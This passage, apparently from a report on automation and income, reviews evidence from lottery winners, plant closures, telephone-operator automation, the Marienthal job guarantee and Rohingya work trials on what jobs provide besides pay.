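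The sociologist Gina Neff told Time (2026) that meaning, connection and purpose "revolve around formal paid employment". Societies have not always been organised this way. Susskind quotes a law in ancient Thebes that barred people from public office unless they had stayed out of trade for ten years. A free Greek could lose status by working, partly because slaves did so much of the labour.

Of the benefits work is said to give besides pay, status depends most clearly on social expectations. German retirees have little trouble with status despite having no job, because nobody expects them to work. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Even if a UBI carried no stigma, people without jobs could still lose status because their neighbours would notice that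 they didn't work.

Social contact also depends partly on the expectation that people will have jobs. Someone without a job has few people to meet on a Tuesday afternoon because most others are at work, and that would change if most people had Tuesdays free.

Susskind therefore warns against applying today's findings to a world in which most adults don't work. The warning is fair for the distant future, but it applies less to the first people AI displaces. As Chan and colleagues point out, if automation is uneven, these people will live among neighbours who still have jobs and still judge people by whether they work.

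A change in attitudes alone is less likely to give people time structure and collective purpose. These require commitments that a person can't drop on a bad day, which a job creates for almost anyone who has one. Unpaid roles can create them too. A volunteer football coach, for example, has to be at the pitch on Saturday because the children will be waiting. But people have to find these roles themselves, and those who most need one may be the least likely to look for it.

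## Lottery winners: what people do when they no longer need a wage

A big lottery win gives someone an income without taking away their job. If people worked only for the wage, anyone who won enough to live on would quit. If jobs also give people things that money can't buy, many winners should stay, perhaps for fewer hours.

Lotteries let researchers measure how unearned money affects work. Comparing rich people with poor people doesn't isolate this effect, since some people are rich because they like to work. People who buy many tickets may differ from people who buy few, but among players with the same number of tickets in the same draw, only chance determines who wins. Researchers can therefore compare winners and losers as they would in a trial, and some of the prizes are far larger than anything a trial has paid. As in the OpenResearch trial, any fall in work is almost entirely an income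 effect.

### Three studies of winners' earnings

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, the Swedish study by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, comes closest to a real trial. It used official records on about 200,000 players of working age. Some belonged to a monthly subscription lottery, and the researchers matched each big winner with up to 100 other players of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets that month. Others had won a place on a morning television show, where they drew a second ticket that decided the size of their prize. A third group had savings accounts that paid out prizes instead of interest. Within each set of comparable players, education and earlier earnings did not predict who won more, as one would expect if the prizes were random.

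Winners' annual earnings before tax fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize. Someone who won a million kronor (about $140,000) earned about 11,000 kronor less a year, or 5.5 per cent of average earnings. The fall began almost immediately and lasted for more than ten years.

*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) compared people who had just won the lottery with people who would win in a later year, because American tax records don't show how many tickets people bought. The sample had 90,731 winners aged 21 to 64 with prizes of at least $30,000. The two groups' earnings moved together until the first group won, and then the first group's wages fell by about 10 per cent. For each extra dollar a year that the prize provided, a household earned 52 cents less, paid 11 cents less tax on its earnings and spent 58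 cents more. The poorest quarter of households cut their earnings by 31 cents per dollar, and the richest quarter by 67 cents.

*Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, by Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote, is the oldest of the three studies and covers people who played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s. It compares 237 winners, whose prizes came in 20 yearly instalments, with 259 people who had won a single small prize. Winners earned about 11 cents less for each dollar of prize money. The study's design is the weakest of the three because only 42 per cent of the winners returned the questionnaire, and those with large prizes were less likely to do so.

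### Why the estimates run from 11 to 52 cents

Most of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured prizes and earnings. Suppose a single 40-year-old wins $500,000 and has $313,000 left after tax. To compare this with a basic income, Golosov and colleagues spread a prize evenly over the rest of the winner's life, up to the age of 80:

yearly income = prize × *r*/(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − 1/(1 + *r*)*ⁿ*)

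Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation and *n* is the number of yearly payments. With 2.5 per cent interest and 41 payments, the $313,000 provides about $12,000 a year. At 52 cents per dollar, the winner's earnings fall by about $6,300 a year.

Imbens and colleagues counted prizes before tax and assumed 10 per cent interest. On that basis, the $500,000 gives the same winner the equivalent of $46,000 a year, and a $6,300 fall in earnings is less than 14 cents per dollar of that income. Golosov and colleagues got 13 cents when they analysed their own winners in a similar way, close to the 11 cents in Massachusetts, so winners in the two American studies responded in broadly similar ways.

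The Swedish study's main estimate is 14 cents for someone who wins at the age of 30. It counts only the winner's own earnings, and it counts them after tax. Golosov and colleagues put both countries on the same footing, one step at a time:

| Fall per extra dollar of yearly income | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Household earnings before tax | 52 cents | 33 cents |
| Winner's own earnings before tax | 43 cents | 27 cents |
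| The same, assuming 1.5% interest instead of 2.5% | 49 cents | 28 cents |
| Winner's own earnings after tax | 41 cents | 14 cents |

Tax accounts for the largest part of the gap between the American and Swedish estimates. A Swede who gives up 28 cents of pay loses only 14 cents of take-home pay, because the state would have taken the rest. The often-quoted contrast between 52 and 14 cents compares American households before tax with Swedish individuals after tax. Measured the same way, the Swedish response is 33 cents, a bit more than a third smaller than the American one. At that rate, the household earnings of the winner in the example would fall by $4,000 a year instead of $6,300.

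The remaining gap seems to be a real difference between the countries, but its cause is unclear. Retirement may explain a little of it. Among Americans who won at 62 to 64, each extra $100,000 raised the chance of leaving work for at least a year by about five percentage points. Cesarini and colleagues found no clear effect on retirement in Sweden, and they point to a pension system that steers most Swedes to stop working at 65. But retirement can't be the main reason for the gap, because Americans in their thirties and early forties cut their earnings by about as much per dollar of yearly income as older winners did.

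The United States and Sweden differ more in how many winners stop working. In the United States, each $100,000 of extra wealth made a winner 3.7 percentage points less likely to have a job. If the effect is proportional to the prize, the 40-year-old with $12,000 a year would be 11 or 12 points less likely to work. The Swedish figure is two points per million kronor, which would make the same person four to five points less likely to work. It counts people as working only if they earn more than about $3,500 a year. The OpenResearch trial paid a similar yearly amount for only three years and reduced employment by 4.1 points. The American lottery evidence therefore supports the worry that a permanent payment would reduce employment more than a temporary one, though the Swedish evidence supports it less.

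Some Swedish lottery winners were paid 10,000 to 50,000 kronor (about $1,400 to $7,000) a month for 10 to 50 years, which is quite like a generous basic income. Relative to the total value of the prize, they cut their earnings by about as much as winners paid all at once. This suggests that the size of a windfall affects earnings more than whether it arrives monthly or as a lump sum.

### Most winners keep working, but many work less

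In the American and Swedish surveys that Chan and colleagues reviewed, between 85 and 89 per cent of lottery winners said they had kept working. Average prizes ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American ones, in 2026 money.

One of these surveys covered 185 winners in Iowa and Ohio. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers*, 63 per cent of them kept working full-time at the same company. *Why keep working after winning a mega lottery* reports that another 10 per cent started a business and 11 per cent went part-time. Winners seem to quit less often than people expect they would. When Gallup asked American workers what they would do if they won $10 million, 31 per cent said they would stop working.

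Older winners were more likely to stop working, as were people for whom work was less important. In *Work centrality and post-award work behavior of lottery winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao measured how important work was to winners by asking them. Winners with interesting or rewarding jobs were more likely to keep working.

These surveys are consistent with the fall in earnings because they count anyone who still works, even someone who has halved their hours. In a group of ten winners who each work 40 hours a week, if one quits and four cut back to 30 hours, 90 per cent are still working but the group's total hours have fallen by 20 per cent.

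Chan and colleagues report that many Swedish winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time and others shortened their working week. In the official records, winning a million kronor reduced work by 1.3 hours a week, or about 4 per cent, and shorter hours explained about four-fifths of the fall in wage earnings. That four-fifths includes people who stopped working altogether, who accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the fall in earnings over the first five years and about a quarter after ten.

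Some American winners apparently used the money to choose a different job. With an extra $10,000 a year, winners who stayed in employment were about two percentage points more likely to have moved to an employer with lower average pay, and about two points less likely to have moved to one with higher pay. Golosov and colleagues think these winners gave up pay for more pleasant work, although tax records don't measure how pleasant a job is. Winners were also more likely to start a business that earned them $15,000 a year or less, but no more likely to start a more profitable one. Both findings suggest that people who need money less care more about the work itself. The Swedish records, however, show no sign that winners changed employer or occupation.

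### Many prizes are too small to live on

A winner who keeps a job may still need the wage. Half of the winners in the American tax records gained $44,000 or less after tax and sharing the prize with any spouse, which works out at about $1,900 a year. Even $400,000, roughly the average prize in the Swedish survey, would give a 40-year-old only about $15,000 a year. Few people could live on that alone, so most of these winners' choices don't show what people do once they no longer need a wage.

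The Massachusetts study includes 43 people who could clearly afford to stop working. Each received more than $100,000 a year for 20 years, in 1986 dollars. The share with any earnings fell from 70 per cent in the year before they won to 33 per cent six years after. Part of that fall was ordinary retirement, since they were 50 on average and a fifth were over 65. But among winners of small prizes, who were slightly older, the share fell only from 69 to 57 per cent.

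The Massachusetts figures look very different from the 85 per cent who kept working in Iowa and Ohio, where many prizes were also large. Forty-three people are too few for a precise estimate, and they had all agreed to take part, so they may not be typical of big winners. But the Massachusetts figures come from Social Security records covering six years, while the surveys depend on what winners reported. A few jackpots can also raise the average prize in a survey well above what most of its winners received. So 85 to 89 per cent is probably too high for people who win enough to live on for good. A sizeable minority of them still seem to keep working, which is harder to explain if a job is worth nothing beyond its pay.

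Winners who keep working may do so for reasons other than meaning. They may want more than the prize can buy, worry that the money will run out, or, in the United States, want to keep their employer's health insurance. Winners can also afford to leave unpleasant jobs, so the jobs they keep are likely to be better than average. Their choices support the claim that work is one source of meaning for many people, but can't show that nothing else could replace it.

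### More satisfied, but not much happier

Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini also asked Swedish lottery players how they felt about their lives. People who had won large sums were more satisfied with their lives, and the gain lasted for years, according to *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary from SOFI, Lindqvist's institute at Stockholm University. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

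The researchers asked players to rate their happiness from 0 to 10 and, separately, to say how satisfied they were with their life as a whole and with parts of it, such as their finances, leisure, home and friends. The mental health score combined questions about anxiety, sleep, concentration and whether they felt important. Someone who has paid off a mortgage may well judge that life is going better without feeling more cheerful day to day. The German cash trial also found a larger gain in life satisfaction than in mental health.

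These results count against the popular belief that sudden wealth ruins people's lives. But they don't show that people can live well without work, because most of the winners still had jobs. Comparing winners who quit with those who kept working wouldn't settle that question either, because quitting, unlike winning, wasn't random. Winners who expected to enjoy free time were presumably more likely to quit.

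### What happens if the jobs are gone

A nurse who wins the lottery can cut her week to three days because the hospital still wants her for those days. If she quits and gets bored, she can probably go back. This option is valuable even to winners who never use it, and a basic income can't provide it if employers no longer need nurses.

Lottery winners are also few, and they live among people with jobs. Like the cash trials, lotteries can't show how wages or social norms would change if everyone received the money. Some winners may keep working partly because their friends and neighbours do, so their choices may exaggerate how much people would want jobs in a society where few people worked.

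If machines took over accounting, accountants could not choose to keep their jobs or work fewer hours, however large their payments were. Lottery winners' money gave them that choice, so their experience can't show how people would cope with losing it.

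## What losing a job does to income, health and life satisfaction

People who have lost a job are, on average, poorer, sicker and less happy than people who have kept one. But this comparison can't show what losing the job did to them, because someone who drinks heavily or has a weak heart is more likely to lose a job. Researchers therefore study plant closures and mass layoffs. When a factory shuts, healthy and capable workers lose their jobs too, so if they later do worse than similar workers elsewhere, losing the job is probably the reason.

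Closures are better evidence than mass layoffs, because an employer that cuts a third of its staff still chooses whom to keep. But layoffs provide larger samples, and researchers can check whether that choice matters. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) repeated their analysis on everyone who had worked at shrinking firms, including those who stayed. If the firms had simply dismissed their least healthy workers, deaths in the whole group would not have risen, but the results matched those for the dismissed workers.

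### Earnings that don't recover

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, studied people in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with one employer. They left between 1980 and 1986, when the employer's workforce had shrunk by at least 30 per cent. The figures for people who left at the end of 1981 show how the method works:

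| Average yearly earnings (1987 dollars) | Left in late 1981 | Stayed with one employer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

The gap in annual earnings between displaced workers and those who kept their jobs grew by about $5,200, nearly a quarter of what the displaced workers used to earn. Comparing only the displaced workers' own pay before and after would show a loss of $2,100, because it leaves out the raises they would have had. Starting that comparison in 1981 would show a loss of only $500, because their pay had started to fall before they left.

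On average, the displaced workers in the study still earned about 25 per cent less five years after losing their jobs. Even those who found work in the same industry lost a lot. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that some had skills worth most to their old employer, while others had earned a union premium or pay that rose with seniority. Over time, they lost much more from lower pay in their new jobs than from the months without work, and unemployment insurance doesn't cover the lower pay.

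These estimates may be too low. The researchers left out the quarter of displaced workers who never again had recorded earnings in Pennsylvania, because some had moved away or become self-employed. Counting them all as earning nothing would add about 15 percentage points to the loss. But people with such long service made up only about 18 per cent of displaced workers nationally, and they had more to lose than most.

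Losing a job reduces earnings more in a recession than when the economy is growing. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used national Social Security records to study men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years with their employer and lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Men displaced in recessions earned 39 per cent less in the first year than they would have otherwise, and 15 to 20 per cent less between ten and twenty years later. Men displaced while the economy was growing earned 25 per cent less at first and about 10 per cent less in the long run.

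Davis and von Wachter estimated that, over 20 years, workers lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings if they lost their job when national unemployment was below 6 per cent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. For someone who used to earn $50,000 a year, that is $70,000 or $140,000. These totals discount future losses by 5 per cent a year, so a dollar lost ten years later counts as 61 cents. Standard economic models of job search predict losses less than a quarter as large, so a forecast of automation that relies on them could badly understate the harm.

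On the same basis, a UBI of $12,000 a year for 20 years is worth about $157,000. Before counting the tax that funds it, this would more than cover the average loss of the $50,000 earner, even in a bad labour market. But the $12,000 paid in the first year wouldn't cover that year's loss, which at 39 per cent is $19,500. Over the full 20 years, the UBI would also replace only slightly more than half of the loss of someone who used to earn $100,000.

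Most people who lose a job lose much less than this. American employers were laying off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think that many, perhaps most, such job losses do little financial harm. The large losses come when people lose jobs they have held for years. The median loss was about as large as the average, so the large losses aren't limited to a few people who never work again. Most displaced workers find another job, but it pays less or offers fewer hours.

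### What happened to the telephone operators

Telephone exchanges are a closer parallel to automation by AI than a declining steelworks, because a machine took over a specific job while demand for the service was growing. In 1920, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, one of the most common jobs for American women. By 1940, mechanical switching served more than half of the US network.

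The national change to dial took 20 years, but a typical smaller city switched all its telephones at once. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared cities that had switched with similar cities that had not. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent after the switch. Operators made up only about 2 per cent of this group's employment at any one time, but few stayed for long, so the change may have eliminated a first job for as many as 10 to 15 per cent of some generations.

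The women who already worked as operators suffered most. Feigenbaum and Gross used family-history records to follow them even if they married and changed their names. Ten years later, they were less likely to be working than similar women in cities without dial telephones, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Older operators were especially likely to have stopped working.

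Later generations of young women were just as likely to have jobs as before. More of them took jobs as typists and secretaries, which paid about as well, or in restaurants, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence of a general fall in wages, though wage data from the period are limited. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which supports the idea that employers find new work for people when machines take over their old work. The recovery was weaker in cities that relied on manufacturing and in places where the Depression had reduced demand.

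So far, AI seems to be hurting young people more than experienced workers, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Many of these young people have found other work, as young people did in the 1920s and 1930s. But the earlier recovery depended on jobs that a telephone switch couldn't do. An AI system that could replace a call-centre worker might also be able to do much of a secretary's job.

### Deaths after a plant closes

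Danish registers link nearly all workers to their employers, hospital records and, if they have died, causes of death. In *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, Browning and Heinesen (2011) used these registers to study 33,070 men aged 20 to 60 who had been in steady, full-time employment and whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. They compared these men with men at stable workplaces, giving more weight to those who resembled the displaced men in age, health, pay, industry and other characteristics.

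In the published version of the study, according to Chan and colleagues, mortality was 79 per cent higher in the year of displacement and still 11 per cent higher 20 years on. The 2011 working paper has slightly different estimates, 84 and 10 per cent, and also reports how many men died:

| Time since the year before closure | Deaths per 100,000 displaced men | Deaths per 100,000 similar men | Extra deaths |
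|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 363 | 197 | 166 |
| 4 years | 1,368 | 1,008 | 360 |
| 10 years | 4,016 | 3,421 | 595 |
| 20 years | 11,666 | 10,558 | 1,108 |

An 84 per cent increase therefore means about one extra death for every 600 men in the year their workplace closed. Over 20 years, there was about one extra death for every 90 men. The working paper's long-run figure of 10 per cent covers all deaths during those 20 years. In the last five years of that period, a displaced man's annual risk of dying was about 7 per cent higher.

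The first-year estimate is based on 120 deaths, so the true increase could plausibly be from 44 to 134 per cent. Most of the extra deaths that year involved heart disease, strokes and other circulatory diseases. Fifteen of the displaced men killed themselves, when about four would have done so at the rate for similar men. Losing a job had no clear effect on deaths from cancer. This pattern fits the idea that sudden stress harms vulnerable people. The long-run figures suggest that closures did not merely bring forward deaths that would have happened within a few years.

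Sullivan and von Wachter also found that long-serving men in Pennsylvania had a 50 to 100 per cent higher risk of death in the year after they lost their jobs. Even two decades later, their annual risk was 10 to 15 per cent higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Men who lost their jobs close to retirement age were hardly affected.

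Lower and less stable earnings may explain much of the long-run rise in deaths among these men. Displacement lowered their long-run earnings by 15 to 20 per cent. Based on the link between earnings and mortality in the Pennsylvania data, a drop of that size would account for half to three-quarters of the rise, and less stable earnings would account for another fifth to a quarter. The calculation assumes that low earnings cause early death, which Sullivan and von Wachter don't claim to have proved. But mortality did rise more among men whose former industry or employer had paid unusually well, and who could therefore expect to lose more pay.

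Research elsewhere gives mixed results. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* used Dutch records and found that a firm's closure raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points, or one extra death for every 167 men. A Swedish study found extra deaths only in the first four years, and a Finnish one found none. In the United States, *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022* (Yu, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) found 19 extra deaths a year for every 10,000 people who had been laid off once, with a margin of error from 1 to 36. These were ordinary layoffs, so poor health may have come before some of them.

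### Less satisfied with life, but in much the same mood

Losing a job lowers people's life satisfaction by more than the lost income can explain, according to the research that Chan and colleagues reviewed, and the harm grows the longer they are out of work. The long-term unemployed generally don't recover much of their former satisfaction, although people do after most other misfortunes, even a death in the family.

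Yet when researchers ask people how they felt during each part of the day, the long-term unemployed report about the same mix of good and bad feelings as people with jobs. One reason is that many people don't enjoy being at work. For example, a man might rate his eight working hours at 5 out of 10 and his eight waking hours at home at 8, for an average of 6.5. After losing his job he worries more, so he rates his hours at home at only 6.5, but he now spends all sixteen waking hours there, so his average is unchanged.

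When asked about life satisfaction, a man who has lost his job has to judge how his life is going, probably by comparing it with what he expected or with other people's lives. Spending an afternoon watching television does little to improve that judgement.

Unemployment may harm mental health even when average moods stay steady. In the year their workplace closed, 357 of every 100,000 Danish men went into hospital with a mental illness, compared with 222 of every 100,000 similar men. That increase, about one man in 740, could easily be too small to show up in a survey of daily moods.

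Economists and psychologists disagree about whether unemployment does lasting psychological harm. Several studies found that people remained less satisfied with their lives after they had found work again, especially if they had been unemployed when young. A recent American study with updated methods challenged this, but a later German study using the same methods still found harm at least five years after people had returned to work. With one such study from each country, it isn't clear whether Americans recover better or the difference comes from the data.

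### Retiring from unemployment

*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014), a German study, offers a way to separate the harm of having no work from the harm of being unemployed. It looked at long-term unemployed people who reached retirement. They had no job before or after retiring, but once they retired, nobody expected them to work any more. The researchers adjusted for changes in income and health.

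Unemployed people's life satisfaction rose considerably in the year they retired, while that of people who retired from a job hardly changed. VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, the same economists' summary of an earlier version of the study, puts the gain at about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for a typical man living with a partner, and almost 0.7 for a man who had been actively looking for work. By comparison, getting married raises life satisfaction by about 0.2. Women who had become unemployed for the first time shortly before retiring gained very little, but those who had been unemployed several times and were still looking for work gained as much as 0.9.

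The economists' explanation is that people feel better when they live up to the norms of their group. People of working age are expected to have a job, so an unemployed 60-year-old falls short of the norm, while a retired person living the same way does not. The gain was even larger when people retired for reasons outside their control, which makes it less likely that they had retired when they were already feeling better.

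But retirement also ends job applications and rejections, and it usually moves people from a benefit that officials can withdraw to a pension that they can't. The people who had been looking for work gained the most, as one would expect if part of the gain was relief at being able to stop. If the more secure income also helped, that would fit David Fryer's view that unemployment hurts people by making it hard to plan. The study is therefore strong evidence that having no job need not make people unhappy, but weaker evidence that the social norm is the whole explanation.

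After retiring, these people reported being as satisfied as they had been before they became unemployed, so unemployment seems to have had no lasting effect on their satisfaction. This doesn't necessarily contradict the German evidence that the effect lasts for years after people go back to work. People may still be afraid of losing a new job, and retirees don't have that worry.

If a social norm of working causes part of the harm, unemployment should hurt less where more people are out of work. A 2003 study of British survey data by the economist Andrew Clark, cited in *Economics for Inclusive Prosperity*, found that unemployed people felt better when unemployment was higher in their region or when their partner was also out of work. The pattern was much stronger among men.

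In Denmark, however, closures raised mortality more in areas with high unemployment, and American workers displaced when unemployment was high lost twice as much income as those displaced when it was low. These findings are compatible with Clark's, because unemployed neighbours may make a man less ashamed of being out of work, but they also compete with him for jobs.

### If many people lost their jobs at once

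Nearly all these people lost income as well as work, and they lived in economies where most adults had jobs. Widespread automation with a generous basic income would change both conditions, so the results might not hold there.

Replacing the lost income would probably prevent some of the harm to health. If the link between earnings and mortality in Pennsylvania is causal, a reliable payment equal to the lost wages could avert a large part of the long-run rise in deaths. It is less clear that the payment would prevent the immediate rise. Denmark has free hospital care and fairly generous unemployment benefits, yet mortality rose about as much in the first year as it did in Pennsylvania. But the benefits didn't fully replace Danish men's wages, so no study shows what happens when people lose a long-held job and none of the income.

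Mass unemployment wouldn't necessarily raise deaths in proportion to those that follow a single closure. Deaths in the whole population tend to fall during recessions. Sullivan and von Wachter suggest this is because the average worker has more time for exercise and sleep and loses little lifetime income, whereas a displaced worker loses a great deal. Someone who lost their job to AI and was fully compensated by the state would have the free time without the loss of income. That is closer to the average worker's position in a recession, except that they might have no job to go back to.

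The effect on life satisfaction would depend on whether people stopped expecting one another to work. For the German retirees, this expectation disappeared almost overnight, but only because people already agree that older people may stop working. A government could classify a displaced 35-year-old accountant as retired, but it couldn't make the accountant or the neighbours see it that way. The German study also included only people who said they didn't want to go back to work.

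Large layoffs also affect people who keep their jobs. Davis and von Wachter found that Americans' fears of losing their job or having their pay cut rose steeply after the financial crisis of 2008, and they count those fears as a harm of recessions in their own right. An income people could rely on might reduce that fear before anyone lost a job. Compensation paid only to people who could prove that automation had harmed them would do this less well.

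Finally, the closure studies mostly followed men who had held steady jobs for years, while the clearest effect of AI by late 2026 was on young people whom employers didn't hire. A 23-year-old who never gets a first office job has no seniority or high salary to lose, and no closure study includes anyone in that position. The experience of the telephone operators' successors suggests that such people can do well if other jobs appear. If those jobs don't appear, the research on scarring suggests that the harm may last longer for young people than for older ones.

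## Guaranteed jobs, retirement and volunteering as substitutes for a market job

Someone whose job disappears might get some of what it provided from a public job, unpaid work or a socially accepted retirement. Millions of people already do one of these things, and researchers have compared some of them with similar people who have an ordinary job, or neither a job nor a substitute.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

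From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service of Lower Austria ran a pilot that offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl. The municipality contains Marienthal, where Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied unemployed families in the 1930s. Kasy and Lehner (2025) helped to design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

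Residents qualified after nine months out of work. They had to attend about eight weeks of training to keep their unemployment benefit, but they could refuse the job that followed without penalty. Nobody who received an offer refused it, but only 80 of the 112 people who qualified during the pilot found a job. A new social enterprise employed 45 of the 80, mostly as carpenters, tailors, gardeners and renovation workers. Another 22 went to ordinary employers who received a wage subsidy, and 13 found ordinary jobs without a subsidy.

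The jobs paid the minimum wage set by collective agreements, about €1,500 a month, less than half the local average. Staff tried to fit the work to the person. A 60-year-old man with several degrees, who had sent more than 600 applications in three years, catalogued Marienthal's history with the local museum. A former canteen worker took an office job at a funeral parlour. Her employer noticed that she could paint, and she now decorates urns.

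Kasy and Lehner made three comparisons. First, they matched the original 62 participants in pairs by age, education, health and other characteristics, and drew lots to decide which person in each pair would start training in October 2020 and which in February 2021. A survey that February compared people who had mostly begun work with similar people who were only starting their training.

This test was fair but short, and people who know a job is coming may already feel better. So Kasy and Lehner also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns without such a programme. To check whether the new jobs had destroyed others, they also compared unemployment in Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of similar municipalities. They published the weights before the pilot began, so they couldn't later choose weights that favoured the programme.

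By February 2021 the early starters had been in work on 53 per cent of the days since October, compared with 6 per cent for the later group. Their average income was €1,280 a month, compared with €888. The survey also asked about Jahoda's latent benefits of work:

| Score from 0 to 100 | Early starters | Later group | Probability of so large a gain by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social recognition | 75 | 62 | 3% |
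| Activity | 67 | 56 | 6% |
| Social contact | 65 | 57 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 62 | 55 | 16% |
| Time structure | 72 | 67 | 17% |
| General wellbeing | 73 | 58 | 3% |

The five latent benefits rose by an average of 9 points. A combined score, which also counts freedom from money worries, rose by 11 points, a gain that would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries. Only 43 people answered these questions, too few to say much about any one benefit. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity describes the improvements in all five as large, but in the randomised comparison the gains in time structure and collective purpose were the smallest and could easily be due to chance. Symptoms of anxiety and depression did not change measurably. A year later, participants' combined score was 13 points higher than that of people in the other towns, although only about three in ten people in those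 towns had answered the survey.

Because the early starters also had 44 per cent more money, the pilot can't show how much of the improvement came from working. Kasy and Lehner think an extra €390 a month is unlikely to explain effects this large. Their view is plausible for social recognition but less so for general wellbeing, which also improved in Germany's cash trial.

Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to below 1 per cent of the working-age population, and short-term unemployment did not rise, which suggests that the programme did not simply shift unemployment to other people. Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point, but roughly a third of the comparison municipalities did at least as well relative to their own forecasts, so this is weak evidence that the programme reduced unemployment across the whole town. There was also no sign that people stopped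 looking for work in order to qualify. Residents who had been unemployed for less than nine months found jobs faster than similar people elsewhere.

According to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, the programme's net cost was about €220 per participant a month, after subtracting savings on benefit payments, the social enterprise's sales and participants' taxes. Participants' incomes rose by €153. The version that a journal accepted in February, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), puts the cost at €237 and the income gain at €102. On either estimate, the state spent more than participants gained in cash, so the case for the programme depends on its other benefits.

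The cost was low partly because Austria already spent a lot on long-term unemployed people. In the comparison towns, the state spent €850 a month per person on benefits and employment programmes. The US government gives childless adults almost nothing, so it would save much less on benefits by employing them.

Participants in Gramatneusiedl spent an average of 771 days in work over three and a half years, compared with 216 days for similar people in the other towns. Nearly all the difference came from subsidised jobs. A larger programme had more success in returning people to ordinary work. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2025) studied an offer of up to two years of fully subsidised employment to long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over. Two years after it ended, participation had raised ordinary employment by 43 percentage points, mostly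 in firms and industries new to the participants. The researchers found no measurable effect on health in the short run.

Some benefits may take decades to appear. Chan and colleagues cite research on the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on environmental projects during the Great Depression. Taking part did not change their wages at first, but it raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent and lengthened their lives by about a year. A randomised trial of Job Corps, a later programme for young people, found similar results.

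These programmes did well in economies where other employers still wanted workers. If automation removed most ordinary jobs, a guaranteed job would be a permanent alternative to the market instead of a route back to it. A government would have to keep finding work that people believed was worth doing, and the participants would be much more typical workers than those in Gramatneusiedl, who had been unemployed for more than four of the previous ten years.

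### The same money with and without work

To separate the value of work from the value of money, an experiment has to pay people the same amount whether or not they work. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment in camps in Bangladesh, among Rohingya refugees who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. The refugees have no legal right to work, and only 11 per cent of the participants had worked in the previous month.

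The researchers randomly assigned 745 adults to three groups for eight weeks. The first group worked an average of three days a week for about two and a half hours a day. They walked around their part of the camp four times a day and marked on a picture sheet what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. All three groups answered a short weekly survey. The second group received as much for the survey as the workers earned, and the third received a token fee.

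| Group | Weekly payment | Change in psychological and social wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 450 taka ($5.30), on average | +0.21 |
| Cash without work | 450 taka ($5.30) | +0.06 |
| Neither | 50 taka ($0.60) | Comparison group |

The index combines standardised measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, social contact, control and stability. Cash had no statistically significant effect on it, but work improved it significantly more than cash did. Workers were ten percentage points less likely than the comparison group to screen positive for depression. They also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, where people can't easily raise their scores to please an interviewer. Unlike the overall index, life satisfaction rose significantly in both the cash and work groups.

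At the end, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week at a range of wages, including zero. About 70 per cent were willing to work for nothing. About 55 per cent (66 per cent in the paper's abstract) still preferred the unpaid week when they could instead get 200 taka, as much as an average participant had in savings, for answering a short survey.

It is less clear what made the job valuable. The main clue is that workers felt more valuable to their families. Cash without work seems to have slightly reduced that feeling among men, while both cash and work increased it among women. This may be because the community expects men to be breadwinners, and unearned money reminds them that they aren't. The timetable doesn't seem to explain the job's value, because workers who received a calendar of their shifts did no better than those who learned their schedule week by week. Social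 contact at work doesn't seem to explain it either, because workers had only a few more conversations than people who received only cash, and the extra ones took place on their days off. The family explanation is tentative because the researchers didn't vary most features of the job at random.

The team then ran a larger trial in the camps with 2,513 households and added a group who did the work without pay (Hsu, Hussam and colleagues, 2024, *The Household at Work*). According to a summary by the research organisation IGC, the unpaid work produced no psychological or social benefits, while paid work again did more than cash, at least for men. The estimated difference for women was also large but could have been due to chance.

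In the camps, neither money alone nor activity alone could replace a paid job. Perhaps a wage shows people that somebody needs their work. This result is hard to reconcile with the first trial, in which some refugees chose to work a week without pay, though they had already held the job for two months and may have grown attached to it.

One partner's work can also affect the other. *Household Preferences for Female Employment* (Hsu, Hussam and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that offered the same six-week job to either the husband or the wife. Women felt better when they worked, but their husbands did not.

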